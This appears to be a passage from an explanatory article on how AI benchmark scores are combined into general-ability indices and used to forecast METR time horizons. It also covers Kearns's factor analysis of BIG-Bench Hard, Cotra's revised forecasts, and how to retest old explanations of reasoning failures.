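Ho and colleagues made several checks with an earlier version that covered 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores. They first compared each model's actual scores with the scores the formula gave. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the average R² was 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. But they had used the same scores to fit the formula, so the result shows only that one number per model summarises the data well, which is easier than predicting new data.

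In their next, harder check, they used about 60% of the models in METR's data to estimate how ability relates to time horizon, then predicted the horizons of the rest. The R² was 0.85, compared with 0.75 for predictions from GPQA Diamond alone. Predictions from SWE-bench Verified were worse than guessing the average, although it tests software work, as METR's tasks do. Combining tests clearly helped here. However, the split was random, so many of the models they predicted probably had both older and newer models in the fitted group. Predicting a successor is harder because no newer models are available for comparison.

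Ho and colleagues came closest to addressing that problem when they pretended it was September 2024 and extended the existing trend by a year. The forecast was slightly too low. Every model that set a new record after that point was a reasoning model, so the forecast had not accounted for a change in how developers trained their models.

### Whether one ability explains the scores

Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks (1 would mean both rank the models identically). Correlations were nearly as high between benchmarks in different subjects (0.68) as between benchmarks in the same subject (0.79). This supports using a single index. It also means that a high score on a mathematics benchmark may reflect general ability as much as anything specific to mathematics.

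The exceptions follow a pattern. Ho's team found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than the index predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for the combinations of benchmarks that account for most of the variation in scores. The first combination accounts for about half and resembles general ability. The second combines strength in agent tasks with weakness in vision and advanced mathematics, and the models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude. This second combination was only borderline significant, but it matches Anthropic's known focus on coding at the time.

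The article gives two possible reasons why scores rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on many kinds of tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Past scores look much the same in either case. But in the contingent world, scores on two tests could stop rising together as soon as a developer stopped working on one of the abilities, and the reasoning in the example with M and N would fail as described above.

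In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns tried to separate several abilities. He used the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles on topics such as logic, sarcasm and the positions of shuffled objects. A standard factor analysis, which looks for a few abilities behind many scores, found one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variation the tests shared. Larger models tended to score higher on this factor, so Kearns suspected it mostly reflected model size.

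Kearns's "structured capabilities" model lets an AI model's size influence several abilities, which then influence the scores, and it allows for error in each test. It also replaces the straight-line relation between ability and score with an S-shaped curve. With these changes, the dominant factor disappeared, and the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns attributes this to including size. However, he also fitted a version with the curve but without size, and its factors split in almost the same way (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve seems to explain most of the change.

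Kearns then took one part of the benchmark at a time, fitted each method to the lowest 80% of scores on that part, and used it to predict the highest 20%. This is a good test of whether findings carry forward, because it uses weaker models' results to predict those of stronger models. The structured model had a lower error than its closest rival on 12 of the 19 parts, with an average squared error of 1.16 against 1.47. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of the average gain came from a single part. Both methods beat predictions from size alone on all 19 parts.

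So there is good evidence that patterns in scores predict better than model size does, but little evidence that Kearns's method is the best way to find those patterns. His data came from a leaderboard that closed in March 2025 because its benchmarks didn't assess the reasoning and agent abilities of newer models. We don't know whether his factors exist in those models.

### Forecasts made from earlier scores

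Ho and colleagues published a growth rate and a formula for converting ability into a time horizon, so readers can test their trend on a later model. Their formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 3 hours in August 2025, and six months of growth at their rate raises that to about 8 hours for February 2026. METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6 that month. The forecast was a little low but well inside METR's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which is so wide that it would also have included a forecast of 60 hours.

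Cotra had to revise her forecast much sooner than she expected. On 14 January 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about 5 hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because progress might have sped up, she chose 24 hours as her central guess, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. By 5 March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she thought this forecast was much too conservative and guessed that the figure would pass 100 hours.

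The new guess for the horizon on 31 December depends heavily on which of METR's three past growth rates one extends from 12 hours on 5 February.

| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 197 days | 38 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 68 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 156 hours |

Even the slowest rate gives much more than 24 hours. But if the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was at the bottom of METR's interval, the slowest rate gives only 17 hours, and Cotra's January forecast no longer looks too low. She also had other reasons for changing her mind. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 software-engineering tasks of over 8 hours at least once, and agents had completed some very precisely specified projects, such as a C compiler, that would take a person weeks or months.

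It is hard to say which forecast was closer, because METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the suite Cotra was writing about and has since introduced harder tasks. Cotra also doubts that the measure keeps its meaning at such lengths, so a forecast can get the number right and still mislead people about what the model can do. Several programmers can usefully split up a month-long project but not a one-hour debugging job. If long projects are mostly collections of shorter tasks, a model that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since splitting a six-month project cleanly enough could itself take two months.

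### When a new score answers an old explanation

Cotra forecast how well models would do, whereas much of the research on reasoning tries to explain why they fail. Whenever a model sets a new record, sceptics argue that a better score on another test doesn't refute such an explanation, and that only a repeat of the original experiment would. They could make the same argument against Bubeck, who dismissed Apple's results as a product of obsolete models.

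The reply is right about explanations of a particular failure. Suppose researchers find that a model relied on a shortcut, and its successor then scores 95%. That score alone can't show whether the successor has learned the general method. The researchers have to repeat the test that exposed the shortcut, for example by changing the symbols or moving the blank cell, and see how much the score falls.

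They should also be careful about how they measure the fall. When Beger's team replaced the digits in ARC-AGI-1 with symbols, GPT-5.2 dropped from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run, a loss of about 0.7 units on the scale of ability and difficulty. A later model that dropped from 98% to 96% would lose about the same amount on that scale, although most people would call its score unaffected. A high score can hide a weakness because the same loss on the scale takes away fewer percentage points near 100%.

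But the sceptics' reply defends fewer of their claims than they sometimes suggest. An explanation that rules out a whole class of achievements can be refuted without rerunning the original experiment. If someone says that language models can't produce an original proof because they only repeat their training data, one original proof is enough to refute them. Without a rerun, Bubeck can't claim that the old weakness has gone, but his critics also can't cite a 2025 experiment as evidence that a 2026 model still has it. Quanta Magazine reports that every researcher it interviewed accepted that negative findings on certain reasoning tasks may not hold for the newest models.

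Scores on different benchmarks are correlated, so a new model that does better on almost all of them will probably do better on an old puzzle too. But the correlation doesn't show how a model gets its answers, so it can't explain the score.

The cause of the errors matters even to people who do not care about the word "reasoning". Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google whose laboratory published results similar to Apple's, told Quanta that people want a system to apply an algorithm reliably, whatever they call it. A company that uses a model for a long procedure needs to know whether the errors will return when the procedure changes.

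An exact repeat may no longer be a fair test, because the original items and their answers have often been public for years. Researchers would do better to keep the design, write new items, and run the old and new models on both sets with the same harness. If the new model does well only on the old items, contamination is the likely reason. If it does well on both sets but its score still drops sharply when the symbols change, the old explanation still fits. When the old model is no longer available, researchers can still use its published answers to compare the two models on the original items, but they can't find out how it would have done on the new ones.
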